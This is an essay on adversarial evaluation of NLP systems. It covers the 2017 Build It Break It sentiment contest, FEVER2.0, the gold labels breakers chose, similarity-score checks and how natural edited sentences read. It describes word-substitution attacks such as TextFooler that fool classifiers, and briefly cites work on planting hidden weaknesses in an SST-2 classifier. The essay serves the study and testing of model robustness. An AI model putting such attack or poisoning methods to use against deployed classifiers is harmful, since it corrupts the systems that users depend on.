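Ohio State's paper includes several labels that a careful reader might dispute. In one pair, the team changed "I think it's a sweet film" to "I think it's a film" and labelled the new sentence negative. Five of the six systems got it wrong. Mahler and colleagues accept that nothing in the sentence is openly negative, but they justify the label with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers normally give as much information as the conversation requires. A reviewer who says only that something is a film has conspicuously failed to praise it, probably because praise would have been false.

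This argument overlooks that the reviewer doesn't criticise the film either. By the same reasoning, the lack of criticism should suggest that the film has no faults. The best reply is that people hold back criticism out of politeness more often than they hold back praise, so an evasive answer usually means dislike. That is true of a friend asked about your screenplay, but less obviously true of film critics. Negative is still a better label than positive, but "neither" is probably best.

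Another original sentence says that a "quirky, snarky contemporary fairy tale could have been a family blockbuster". The team changed "could" to "should" and the label from negative to positive, and again five systems got the new sentence wrong. The argument for the new label is that "should have been" can mean that the film deserved a bigger audience. But people also use "should have been" for wasted opportunities, as when they complain that a disappointing film should have been a blockbuster with that cast and budget.

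Utrecht's work makes the positive label look less secure. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil changed a sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* to say that it "could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation", and labelled it negative because the wording implies that the film is not one. "Should have been a family blockbuster" likewise implies that the film was not a blockbuster. But being well acted is a merit of the film, whereas being a blockbuster may just mean selling a lot of tickets, which a good film can fail to do. The positive label is therefore defensible if "blockbuster" means box-office success. If it means a certain kind of crowd-pleasing film, the sentence is a complaint, and a system that labelled both versions negative was right.

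The third case is "This is not one of the worst movies of the year", which the team labelled negative. A reviewer who denies that a film is among the year's worst has probably considered the possibility, and would be unlikely to say this about a film they loved. But the sentence literally rejects a severe criticism, so if other critics have panned the film, the reviewer is defending it and the natural label is positive.

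A wrong label would have helped the builders here. All six systems agreed with the team's labels, so if the correct label for the edited sentence is positive, the pair should have broken all of them.

The type of edit doesn't settle whether the label changes, so a reader has to understand the sentences. In the Ohio State pairs, adding "not" to the "worst movies" sentence kept the label, according to the team, but removing "not" from a sentence saying that a screenwriter "has not quite brought it off" changed it. The team also swapped the two halves of several sentences joined by "but", on the theory that the second half usually decides the sentiment. In one review, the sentiments were "right on the money" but the execution fell short, and the team changed the label to positive after putting the compliment last. It kept the negative label when it reversed "Big on slogans, but low on personality".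 The team is probably right about both, since few people consider slogans a merit in a film.

### Sentences with no right label

All three cases are harder because the contest had only two labels. The organisers left sentences rated between 0.4 and 0.6 out of the training data, but they describe no such filter for the edited sentences. A breaker could edit a clear sentence into one that the organisers would have excluded.

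A small edit is quite likely to remove the evidence for the old label without supplying any for the new one. Changing "a sweet film" to "a film", for example, deleted a compliment but added no criticism. Utrecht turned a statement praising a film into the question "Is this an exceptional science fiction film…?" and labelled it negative. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil argue that the question is rhetorical and implies doubt. They may be right, but they also describe the speaker as not committing to a positive statement, which is different from making a negative one.

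Ohio State's edit from "The performances are uniformly superb" to "The marketing was uniformly superb" has a similar problem. The team labelled the new sentence negative, and every system got it wrong. The sentence works well as a joke about a bad film. But the contest's web page defined the task as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative "toward the movie", and taken literally, this one expresses no opinion of the movie.

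When the edited sentence is neutral, the breaker's choice of label decides the result. Suppose the original is positive and a system answers "positive" to both sentences. The system breaks if the breaker labels the edited sentence negative and passes if the breaker labels it positive. Neither label is right, so neither result is useful evidence about the system. A system that answers "neutral" gives the best answer but is marked wrong whichever label the breaker picks.

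Utrecht's five-star question does not solve this. It pushes lukewarm sentences towards "negative", since a reviewer who thinks a film is fine gives it three stars. A rule that gives every mild opinion the same label is consistent, but a system trained on clear cases can't be expected to follow it.

Adding a neutral label would help with some sentences, but Staliūnaitė and Bonfil point out that it would not cover sentences with several plausible interpretations. If everyone rates "I think it's a film" at 0.5, "neutral" is the right label. If half the raters read "should have been a family blockbuster" as praise and give it 0.9, and the other half read it as a complaint and give it 0.1, the average is also 0.5, but hardly anyone thinks the sentence is neutral. FEVER's third label, NotEnoughInfo, moved some of the disagreement to a new boundary, as with the claim that Shakira is Canadian.

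A simpler remedy is to apply the training filter to the breakers' sentences, by asking several people to rate each one and dropping those that score between 0.4 and 0.6. This would remove neutral sentences and sentences on which readers are evenly split. It would also remove some of the understatement and irony that the linguists on the breaker teams most wanted to test. That loss seems acceptable, because a sentence that divides human readers can't show that a system has misclassified it.

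### Similarity scores

Researchers who generate thousands of edited sentences by program can't easily have people read them all, so they often use another program to check whether the meaning stayed the same. The check is needed because edits meant to preserve the label often change it. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes work in which a significant share of such edits changed the label or made human raters disagree strongly.

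The usual check is a sentence-similarity score. A model called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors **u** and **v**:

> cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The program accepts an edit if the score is above some threshold. This assumes that sentences with similar vectors have similar meanings and so the same label.

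Swapping a word for its antonym can change the label while keeping most of the wording. "Every actor in this movie is horrible" and "Every actor in this movie is wonderful" have opposite labels but share six of their eight distinct words (75%). "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" have the same label but share only two of seven (29%, counting "I'm" as one word). A score that mostly tracks wording will therefore approve the edit that changed the label and may reject the one that kept it. Chen and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between distance and the correct label, since an edit that keeps the label can lie further from the original than one that changes it.

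Recent tests suggest that encoders' similarity scores still depend mostly on wording, even though encoders do more than count shared words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a program meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" so that it began "Administer the study drug". The edit scored 0.9608, and the program flagged only scores below 0.60. It missed all 56 meaning-changing edits that Frias tried.

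A stricter threshold would not have fixed the problem. The meaning-changing edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so any cut-off that caught most of the bad edits would also have rejected many good ones. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test items, the program's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on good and bad edits) never exceeded 0.58, and guessing would give 0.5. The program did especially badly when an edit weakened "must" to "should". That is worrying for film reviews, because so much in the blockbuster sentence depended on "could" and "should".

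Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared about the same amount of wording with the original. On these, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher score about 79% to 90% of the time. This suggests that some encoders' scores reflect meaning when the amount of shared wording is held constant, but breakers don't hold it constant. When Frias put one of these encoders into the alarm program and tested it on separately written edits, it did no better than chance. The study is small, with ten pairs in each category and labels from one annotator, and its sentences are short software and clinical instructions, so the exact figures may not apply to reviews.

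Other work also suggests that similarity scores can miss a reversal in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their similarity score is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives a likely reason: such scores mainly measure whether two texts share a topic, and a sentence and its negation do. When Tosun and Ezerceli built a Turkish synonym collection in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), raising the similarity threshold often failed to keep opposites out of the same group.

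The most relevant comparison with human judgement comes from *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), because it used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences from the same collection as the 2017 training data. The paper studied edits that plant hidden weaknesses in a classifier, and found no strong correlation between human annotations and either of two automatic scores, the widely used Universal Sentence Encoder score and ParaScore. The method that altered the original text least usually scored best on the automatic measures, as one would expect if they follow wording. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) likewise concludes that cosine similarity and BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's vectors, are not effective measures of the quality of adversarial sentences. It warns that an antonym could pass a check based on BERTScore.

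Checking the label is more important when a program proposes the edits, because its replacements often don't fit the original meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that one attack program had replaced with supposed synonyms in news stories. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the word as the original sentence used it, though this figure is approximate because another program had to guess each word's intended sense. Most of the rest matched some other sense of the word, as if "I highly recommend it" had become "I highly urge it". BERT's 30 best suggestions for a blanked-out word contained on average 0.08 true synonyms and 0.06 antonyms, so an attack that draws on such a list is nearly as likely to find an antonym as a true synonym. Chiang and Lee also found that similarity thresholds did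 not reliably remove bad replacements.

In a contest like the one in 2017, a more basic limitation of similarity scores is that a high score doesn't help the organisers tell whether the breaker chose the right label. Good edits are small whether they preserve or change the label, so both kinds should score highly.

### Language models as label checkers

Asking a language model to label the edited text at least checks the label itself. *LBA* (2026) reports cosine similarity for its adversarial texts, and also the share of them that GPT-4o gives the original correct label. This would catch many crude antonym swaps. GPT-4o would probably label the "wonderful" example correctly, but its label for "I think it's a film" would not show how human readers interpret the sentence.

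*perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording text, uses a language model and edit distance to check the result. The model judges whether the meaning stayed the same. Edit distance shows whether the wording changed enough for that judgement to be informative, since a model can easily approve a text that is almost identical to the original. The paper says that these measures characterise how faithful the rewording is but do not guarantee it.

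Many apparent failures of a fact-checking system can disappear when someone checks what the rewritten claims mean. In *AtomEval*, Cen (2026) asked language models to rewrite false claims from FEVER so that they would fool a fact-checking system but stay false in the same way. One original claim was "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010", but according to the evidence, it was made in 2007. One model's rewrite changed the year to 2007 and added a rumour about when the film was shot. If the system then answers "Supported", it may have recognised the correct date, but an attacker who still treats the claim as refuted would count this as a success.

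Human annotators judged slightly more than half of such rewrites (217 of 420) invalid, but some of these still had the right label. One rewrite about the painter Bob Ross invented a career as a CIA operative, which changed the original claim without making it any truer. The figure therefore overstates how many false breaks these rewrites would cause in a contest like FEVER2.0, where a claim needed the right label but did not have to match an earlier claim.

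Cen then built an automatic check that splits a claim into a subject, a relation, an object and any modifier, and looks for a change in one part while the others stay the same. With this check, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 55.79% to 33.5%. Comparing the parts separately should make a changed date or a reversed relation easier to spot. But the check still uses similarity scores to decide whether two parts match, so it may still mistake some opposites for matches. It found about 82% of the changed relations that annotators had marked but only 61% of the contradictions.

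Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, say that an effective attack has to lower the system's performance while keeping the label consistent and the text fluent, but they found no standard framework for evaluating this. For a contest with a few hundred pairs, the organisers can have people read every edited sentence. With many thousands, they could have a language model label the sentences and have people read those where its label differs from the breaker's. People would also need to read a random sample of the rest, because the model and the breaker may both have given the same wrong label.

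## Checking that the wording is natural and grammatical

A sentence can have the right label and still read so strangely that a system's failure on it is hard to interpret. Organisers therefore want the wording to be natural, but "natural" can mean at least four things:

- A grammatical sentence follows the rules of some variety of the language.
- A fluent sentence is one that readers get through without stumbling.
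- A sentence is plausible in its domain if somebody might write it there, for instance in a film review.
- A sentence is likely to occur if people often write sentences like it.

One of Ohio State's edited sentences meets some of these standards and fails others. The original said that the screenwriter Ross had taken a risk "and he has not quite brought it off". The breakers removed "he" and "not", which left "Ross has taken a risk, and has quite brought it off", and changed the label to positive. Mahler and colleagues concede that the new sentence is slightly degraded and that readers often find this use of "quite" archaic or pretentious. A speaker would also stress the word, which the written sentence can't show. They add that whether the sentence is acceptable depends on dialect, since some team members had come across similar ones in British English.

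The sentence is grammatical in at least one variety of English, though many American readers would stumble over it. It is plausible in a film review, because critics sometimes write pretentiously, but it is unlikely to occur because "not quite" is much more common.

Four of the six systems got the edited sentence wrong, and its wording makes it harder to say why. They may have missed the removal of "not", which the breakers wanted to test, or the unusual "quite" may have caused the error. The breakers could have separated these explanations by also submitting "has brought it off", which has the same label and no odd phrasing. If a system fails on that version too, "quite" is probably not the main problem.

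A sentence can also be grammatical and still look wrong. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied TextFooler, a program that swaps words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. It turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but hard to imagine in a review.

Real reviews can be ungrammatical. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) quotes an IMDb review that complains about big-name stars who "can be part of the one of the dullest movies". The extra "the" is a mistake, but readers gave the review 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness.

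Sometimes the wording is fine and only the message is unusual. Ohio State changed "An inspiring story for teens and up" to "An inspiring story for racists", and all six systems got the new sentence wrong. Very few reviews contain that sentence, but a hostile critic could write it and any reader would understand it.

### Real reviews as the starting point

The 2017 contest had no separate check on wording. The organisers relied on the rule that breakers had to edit a supplied sentence, taken from Rotten Tomatoes reviews of films from 2003 to 2005. A small edit should leave the sentence sounding like a review, but the rule controls only the original sentence, and the doubts are nearly always about the edited one. A breaker could, for example, add a phrase that no critic would use.

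Real film criticism isn't a very clear model of normal English either. Morris and colleagues quote a genuine Rotten Tomatoes sentence that reads "A grating, emaciated flick." A judge who didn't know its source might well suspect that a program had clumsily swapped in synonyms.

Mahler and colleagues had no empirical way to check whether their sentences sounded like real reviews, and they thought unnatural or out-of-domain sentences would probably break systems more easily. They also decided against significance tests, partly because they were unsure whether their examples represented the hard cases that occur naturally. Their high break rate is therefore good evidence of how the systems handle the sentences they wrote, but weaker evidence of how often the systems would fail on ordinary reviews.

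The two teams that used programs to generate sentences had to filter the results. Li and colleagues at the University of Melbourne kept 42 pairs, about 8% of the 521 supplied sentences, and people had repaired some of these by adding or deleting "a" or "the". The team dropped garbled output and pairs with doubtful labels. They also dropped pairs that barely affected the classifier they were practising on, because these seemed unlikely to fool other systems, so 8% isn't the share of sentences with acceptable wording. They don't say how many pairs they dropped for each reason.

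Some of the program's output was grammatical but strange. Li and colleagues give the example "I don't like this lovely movie", which contradicts itself unless the writer is being ironic. A grammar checker would pass it, so a person has to notice that it makes little sense as a review.

The fourth breaker team, from the Vilnius company VTeX, trained a neural network to reproduce review sentences, then retrained it separately on positive reviews, on negative reviews and on both together. The team hoped the positive version would make a sentence more positive and the negative version would make it more negative. According to the team's account, which Ettinger and colleagues print, half of the generated sentences contained a marker for an unknown word, and the team discarded them. Many others had not changed. About 150 had, and the team hand-picked 100 whose changes were "meaningful".

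A meaningful change can still be ungrammatical. In one VTeX pair, the original says that good intentions have rarely come in "such a sticky package". The edited version replaces "sticky" with a word that begins with a vowel but doesn't change "a" to "an". One system, which counts sequences of up to three words, got the edited sentence wrong. The incorrect article probably wasn't the cause, but it did alter some of the sequences that this system counts. Correcting it would have ruled out that explanation.

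### Grammar in FEVER2.0

FEVER2.0 counted an ungrammatical claim as incorrect even if its label was right. In their study of automatic attacks, Thorne and colleagues point out that a claim with deliberate typing errors would be incorrect under this rule, even though such errors are unlikely to change its meaning.

The guidelines also required a claim to name the people and things it was about, because a system needs a name to search for. A paraphrasing program that replaced names with pronouns therefore produced claims that counted as incorrect, even though pronouns are natural and grammatical.

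A rewording can also be grammatical but make a claim incorrect by changing its meaning. One hand-written rule turned claims of the form "X is a Y" into "There is a Y called X". This usually worked, but it turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer", which means that the person's name is "Chinatown's producer". Thorne and colleagues give this as an example of the incorrect claims their rules produced.

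Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, provide the most detailed figures on grammar. They submitted 203 claims and report judgements on 101 of them. Annotators found 23 of the 101 ungrammatical, and nine of these also had the wrong label. Kim and Allan say that the ungrammatical claims "evenly appeared among all the cases", but their own counts don't support this:

| Type of claim | What it tested | Ungrammatical |
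|---|---|---|
| EntityLess | Finding a page without a name to search for | 1 of 5 |
| EntityLinking | Recognising a less familiar name | 1 of 5 |
| SubsetNum | Comparing the areas of two regions | 8 of 47 |
| Controversy | Noticing that the next sentence denies a statement | 2 of 7 |
| NotClear | Handling facts that Wikipedia calls unclear | 8 of 20 |
| FiniteSet | Understanding what "last" rules out | 3 of 5 |
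| NE | Nothing difficult; added to balance the labels | 0 of 12 |

The rate was 40% for NotClear, 17% for SubsetNum and 0% for the claims that only balanced the labels. The groups are small, so chance may explain part of the difference. NotClear also accounts for eight of the nine claims that were both ungrammatical and mislabelled.

Kim and Allan generated the SubsetNum claims from a template and wrote all the others by hand. Of the hand-written claims, 15 of 54 (28%) were ungrammatical, compared with 8 of 47 (17%) from the template. This evidence comes from only one team, but it suggests that people who write their own test sentences can't assume the grammar is correct.

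Many of the errors may have been trivial. Kim and Allan print one example of each difficult type, and three of the six are missing a "the". One contains the phrase "proved Droz-Farny line theorem", and another contains "in Republic of Ireland". The three come from Controversy, NotClear and FiniteSet, the types with the highest rates of ungrammatical claims. Kim and Allan don't say what the annotators objected to, but missing articles are a likely candidate.

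If so, some of these claims broke the rules but were still useful as tests. Any reader can understand a claim about "Republic of Ireland" without "the". The missing word probably had little effect on the search for evidence either, since Thorne and colleagues found that adding common words like "the" and changing the word order barely affected most systems' searches. It might have affected the step that compares the claim with the evidence. Adding "the" and running the claim again would be a better test than rejecting it.

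### Asking readers what sounds natural

Early studies of machine-made edits used very few raters. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, two native English speakers completed each rating task on 100 test sentences. They rated grammar from 1 to 5 without knowing which sentences the program had altered. Two careful raters can catch obvious nonsense, but they are too few to show how much ordinary readers disagree.

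Morris and colleagues mixed film-review sentences that TextFooler had altered with genuine ones. For each sentence, they asked ten people whether it was real or computer-altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised altered text in 570 of 1,000 judgements, but wrongly labelled genuine text as altered in 186 of 1,000.

A contest that rejected every sentence that at least one of ten judges found suspicious would be far too strict. If each judge had an independent 18.6% chance of suspecting a genuine sentence, this rule would reject about 87% of them. Suspicions probably cluster on the odder sentences, which would make the figure lower, but the rule would still reject too many. Morris and colleagues instead suggest setting a maximum share of judges who may call a sentence altered. To choose that share sensibly, organisers also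 need to test some unedited sentences.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger survey of 378 adults, whose English ranged from limited to native. They used over 3,000 original and altered reviews of films and services, with the alterations made by nine attack programs. In the main part of the survey, each participant read five altered texts and five originals, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. Participants called 60.3% of the altered texts computer-altered and identified 52.38% of the changed words.

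This is close to the 57% that Morris and colleagues found, which suggests that people can spot a lot of machine-made word swaps. The figure probably overstates what people would notice in everyday reading, because participants had read at the start of the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some of the words.

Both results concern edits by programs and may not apply to human breakers. A program can swap words without testing whether the sentence still sounds natural, which is how TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick". A linguist would be unlikely to make that edit.

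Mozes and colleagues studied human edits and found that people did less well than one might expect. They asked 43 crowd workers to make a classifier misclassify IMDb reviews by replacing single words while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers could see how each change affected the classifier. Four attack programs altered the same 170 reviews, and a separate group of 120 people rated naturalness on a five-point scale. The researchers also ran a grammar checker on every review.

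| Who made the edits | Average fall in naturalness | Reviews with more grammar errors than the original |
|---|---|---|
| SememePSO (program) | 0.17 | 22.4% |
| People | 0.27 | 34.7% |
| Genetic (program) | 0.32 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler (program) | 0.68 | 56.5% |
| BAE (program) | 0.89 | 92.4% |

People came second on both measures. The naturalness figures cover only edits that kept the original sentiment, whether or not they fooled the classifier. Among those that did fool it, human edits lowered naturalness by 0.50, a larger drop than three of the programs caused. None of the differences between people and programs was statistically significant, but this isn't strong evidence that their edits were equally natural, because fewer than 50 human edits both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment.

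The workers also had a harder job than contest breakers because they couldn't insert or delete words, whereas an Ohio State linguist could rewrite a whole phrase to make it read smoothly. So although the study shows that human authorship doesn't guarantee natural wording, we can't use it to judge how natural the 2017 sentences were.

Its grammar figures also need care, because the checker flagged an average of 10.8 errors in the original, unedited reviews. Some are real mistakes by users, but others may come from how the researchers prepared the text, since the printed examples have "i ve" for "I've". An organiser who uses such a checker should count only the errors that an edit adds.

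### Should organisers require natural wording?

The main argument for requiring natural, grammatical wording is that strange wording makes a system easy to break. If a breaker can write anything, a failure may show only that the system has never seen such text. Mozes and colleagues' preparatory exercises support this. When workers could replace words without regard to meaning or grammar, they fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews. With restrictions on both, the rate fell to 49%, even though the workers had had more practice by then.

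Morris and colleagues' results suggest that limits on meaning reduce an attack's success rate much more than a grammar check does. They made a stricter version of TextFooler, with a grammar checker and tighter limits on how far the meaning could drift. On sentences from film reviews, its success rate was 10.6%, down from 86.6% for the original. Turning off only the grammar checker raised the rate to 11.6%, while turning off only the limit on how much a replacement word could differ from the original word raised it to 52.9%. The limits on meaning probably excluded a lot of bad grammar too, but once they were in place, ungrammatical wording gave the attacker very little extra help.

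Good writers don't seem to need bad English to fool a system. In another preparatory exercise, the workers wrote reviews from scratch and fooled the classifier 80% of the time. This fits with Ettinger and colleagues' suggestion that later contests might let breakers write both sentences of a pair, since breakers have less reason to write awkwardly when they don't have to fit an idea into someone else's sentence.

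Dyrmishi and colleagues give a different reason to require natural wording. They say unnatural texts are not a relevant threat, because someone who sends a phishing email or spreads fake news has to fool human readers as well as the filter. An email with bizarre vocabulary might get past the filter, but the recipient would be suspicious. This is a good reason to require natural wording in a test of spam filters. It is a weaker reason in a contest about film reviews, where nobody is trying to deceive the reader and the organisers want to test the system's language understanding.

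The case against a strict requirement starts from the purpose of the 2017 contest. The organisers wanted sentences that might be improbable given the training data but that a reasonable system should still handle. Ettinger and colleagues argue that the usual way of training systems encourages them to ignore anything rare. Ignoring negation, for example, lowers a system's training score only slightly because negation is infrequent. Requiring breakers to write only likely sentences would defeat the contest's purpose, since ordinary test sets already contain such sentences.

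They also point out that some users will try to break any released system for fun. Others will write badly. The IMDb user's "part of the one of the" is a mistake from an actual review, and a system that misread the review because of it would have a real fault.

This argument justifies only the errors that people make. Morris and colleagues compared the mistakes in original and machine-altered reviews and found several kinds that were far more common in the altered ones. For instance, the grammar checker found "a" before a plural noun 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. Careless users rarely write phrases like "a grates, lanky flick", so such phrases are a poor test of how a system copes with those users.

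A sentence should therefore not have to be likely, and it should have to be perfectly grammatical only where the task demands it. It seems more important that readers understand the sentence easily and that its oddness isn't another possible explanation for the failure. Pairing sentences helps rule out that explanation, because a typing error that appears in both can't be the difference between them. If only the edited sentence has the error, the breaker should either correct it or say that the pair is meant to test it. FEVER2.0 had no paired sentences, so its organisers had a better reason to insist on clean wording.

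Organisers could check the rest by asking readers to judge the original and edited sentences separately, and querying an edited sentence only if they find it clearly stranger than its original. This needn't be expensive. Morris and colleagues paid five cents for each judgement of whether a text was real. At that price, ten judgements on each of Ohio State's 99 edited sentences and 99 originals would have cost $99, before any fees.

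## Settling disputed gold labels

Readers can agree that a sentence is natural and still disagree about its label, and then somebody has to decide which label counts. In 2017 the breaker decided, and in FEVER2.0 the organisers did. Later projects gave the job to other people. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had crowd workers write sentences that they expected a model to misjudge, and other crowd workers checked the label whenever the model disagreed with the writer. DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) gives the rules of a contest in which teams wrote questions to fool a question-answering model and an expert checked the questions afterwards. (DADC stands for dynamic adversarial data collection, in which people write inputs while a live model answers them.)

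| Contest or dataset | Who settles the label | When | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build It Break It, 2017 | The breaker who wrote the sentence | On submission | Teams could compare it with crowd workers' labels, but the breaker's label still counted |
| FEVER2.0, 2019 | The organisers | After submission | The published rules describe no appeal |
| Adversarial NLI, 2019 | Two other crowd workers, and a third if they split | Once the model has failed | The checkers can overrule the writer, who has no right of reply |
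| DADC, 2022 | An expert validator | After the submission window closes | Breakers can dispute the software's verdict on an answer |

### Why failures collect wrong labels

Even when only a small share of gold labels are wrong, a large share of the recorded system failures may not be real failures. Suppose breakers write 1,000 inputs for a two-label task, and 5% of the gold labels are wrong. A system gives the true answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the labeling errors.

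The system gets 95 of the 950 correctly labelled inputs wrong, and these are real failures. It gives the true answer to 45 of the 50 mislabelled inputs, and the contest counts all 45 as failures. On the other five, its wrong answer matches the wrong label, so it gets credit. Labelling errors therefore account for 45 of the 140 counted failures, or 32%.

If *e* is the share of wrong labels and *a* is the system's true accuracy, the general formula is:

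> Share of counted failures that are false = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

With 5% of labels wrong, better systems produce the following results per 1,000 inputs:

| True accuracy | Real failures | Right answers counted as failures | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

As systems improve, real failures become rarer, but breakers still mislabel inputs at the same rate. Once a system is as accurate as the labels, half of the failures counted against it are caused by labelling errors.

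The share of failures with a wrong gold label depends on the assumptions. With three or more labels, the system and the gold label can both be wrong but disagree. If they never agree on a wrong label, the contest counts all 50 mislabelled inputs as failures, and 34% of the failures at 90% accuracy have a wrong gold label, though in five of those cases the system was also wrong. The calculation also treats each input separately. For pairs like those of 2017, if only the edited sentence can have a wrong label and the system's errors on the two sentences are independent, the shares are about 19% at 90% accuracy and 72% at 99%. These are lower than for single inputs because a pair gives the system two chances to make a real mistake.

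The assumption that system mistakes and labelling mistakes are unrelated is probably false, since a sentence that confuses a system may also confuse the person labelling it. This could raise the share of recorded failures that are false, because confusing sentences get more wrong labels. It could also lower that share, because a system that misreads a sentence the same way the breaker did will match the wrong label, and no failure will be recorded.

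Adversarial NLI allows a rough comparison with real data. Its task is natural language inference, in which the system reads a passage and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, with a stronger model after the first, and report how often the model disagreed with the writer and how often other annotators confirmed the failure.

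| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Confirmed failures | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |
| All | 18.54% | 9.52% | 51% |

Reviewers confirmed only about half of the apparent failures, and a smaller share against the stronger models, as expected from the arithmetic. The higher limit on attempts may also have lowered the share. Writers had up to five attempts to fool the model in the first round and ten in later rounds, and someone on a ninth attempt may be less careful about the label.

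An unconfirmed failure doesn't always have a wrong label, because people may have disagreed about it. But when Nie and colleagues trained models on separate, equal amounts of confirmed and unconfirmed failures, the confirmed ones were much more useful. In the later rounds, models trained on the unconfirmed ones did no better than random guessing. If most of those labels had been sound, the models should have learned something from them.

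### Checking only the contested labels

After the 2017 contest, Ettinger and colleagues proposed adding a phase in which outsiders, such as crowd workers, would validate the breakers' labels. They suggested that, to save time and money, this phase could cover only the labels that builders or other breakers contested.

Checking only the counted failures can save a lot of work. In the example with 90% accuracy, the organisers would check 140 inputs instead of 1,000 and would find 45 of the 50 wrong labels. Adversarial NLI used roughly this method. Annotators checked an example only if the model had disagreed with the writer, which happened less than a fifth of the time.

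The organisers would miss the five inputs on which the system made the same mistake as the breaker. After the check, the system would appear to be right 905 times when it was right only 900. This error hardly matters here, but it would matter more if systems and breakers often misread the same sentences.

Even when both builders and breakers can object, a wrong label that hides a real failure can still go unchallenged. A builder has good reason to challenge labels that produced false failures, but not ones that hid real failures. A rival breaker will challenge the same labels as the builder because it also wants to remove the other team's breaks. Only the team that chose the label would gain from correcting one that hid a break, and it presumably thinks the label is right. For example, Ohio State's team gave "not one of the worst movies" a doubtful negative label, but all six systems agreed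 with it, so nobody had a motive to complain.

Organisers can reduce the problem by also checking a random sample of uncontested labels. In a contest with a few hundred hand-written inputs, they might as well check every label, because checking an input takes far less time than writing one. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, report that their team spent nearly 30 hours in sessions, some with two or three people present, to write 100 questions.

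### FEVER2.0 and the unclear theorem

The FEVER2.0 organisers checked every submitted claim, and Thorne and Vlachos explain that they limited the number of claims per team to make this possible. Across the submissions that Thorne and colleagues list, the organisers rejected between 9% and 35% of claims. Their check was clearly better than letting the breakers judge their own claims, since the organisers had no points at stake and knew the guidelines best. But when the organisers made a debatable decision, the breakers may not have learned the reason.

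The clearest case is the set of claims that Kim and Allan called NotClear. They looked for Wikipedia sentences saying that something "is not clear" and wrote claims that stated the unclear thing as fact. They labelled all 34 claims NotEnoughInfo and expected systems to rely on the relevant sentence and answer Supported or Refuted. The annotators judged 20 of the claims and rejected the labels of 17 of those.

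One of the rejected claims was "In 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved Droz-Farny line theorem." According to Wikipedia, Droz-Farny stated the theorem in 1899, "but it is not clear whether he had a proof".

The case for NotEnoughInfo is that the claim is about whether a man proved a theorem and, according to Wikipedia, nobody knows whether he did. He may have had a proof that he never published. The test in FEVER's guidelines is whether the evidence gives strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it, and the Wikipedia sentence gives neither.

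The case for Refuted is that the claim presents the proof as an established fact, and Wikipedia says it isn't. If a student wrote that Droz-Farny proved the theorem in 1899, a teacher checking Wikipedia would mark it as a mistake. The contrast between "stated" and "proved" also suggests that a reader shouldn't credit him with a proof. The name NotEnoughInfo may have misled some annotators, because Wikipedia does contain information on this question.

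NotEnoughInfo seems the better label to me as a matter of the guidelines, 

because the teacher is correcting what the student can show, whereas the claim is about what Droz-Farny did.

Kim and Allan could not tell whether the annotators had accepted the "not clear" sentences as evidence or had found evidence on other pages. They probably accepted the sentences. If the annotators had found nothing relevant, they would have accepted NotEnoughInfo, and it would be a strange coincidence if other pages settled 17 of 20 questions described as unclear on Wikipedia. This doesn't explain why they accepted NotEnoughInfo for the other three claims. Those claims may have been different, or the annotators may have been inconsistent.

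The submission format may have contributed to the dispute because it required no evidence for a NotEnoughInfo claim. Kim and Allan therefore did not include the sentences that their labels depended on, and the annotators may have judged the claims without seeing the breakers' best argument.

This dispute accounts for most of the team's rejected labels. Kim and Allan report judgements on 101 claims, and the annotators rejected the labels of 26, of which 17 were NotClear claims. They rejected only nine labels (11%) among the 81 claims of other types. Even if the team had won the dispute, eight of the 17 NotClear claims would still have counted as incorrect because they were also ungrammatical.

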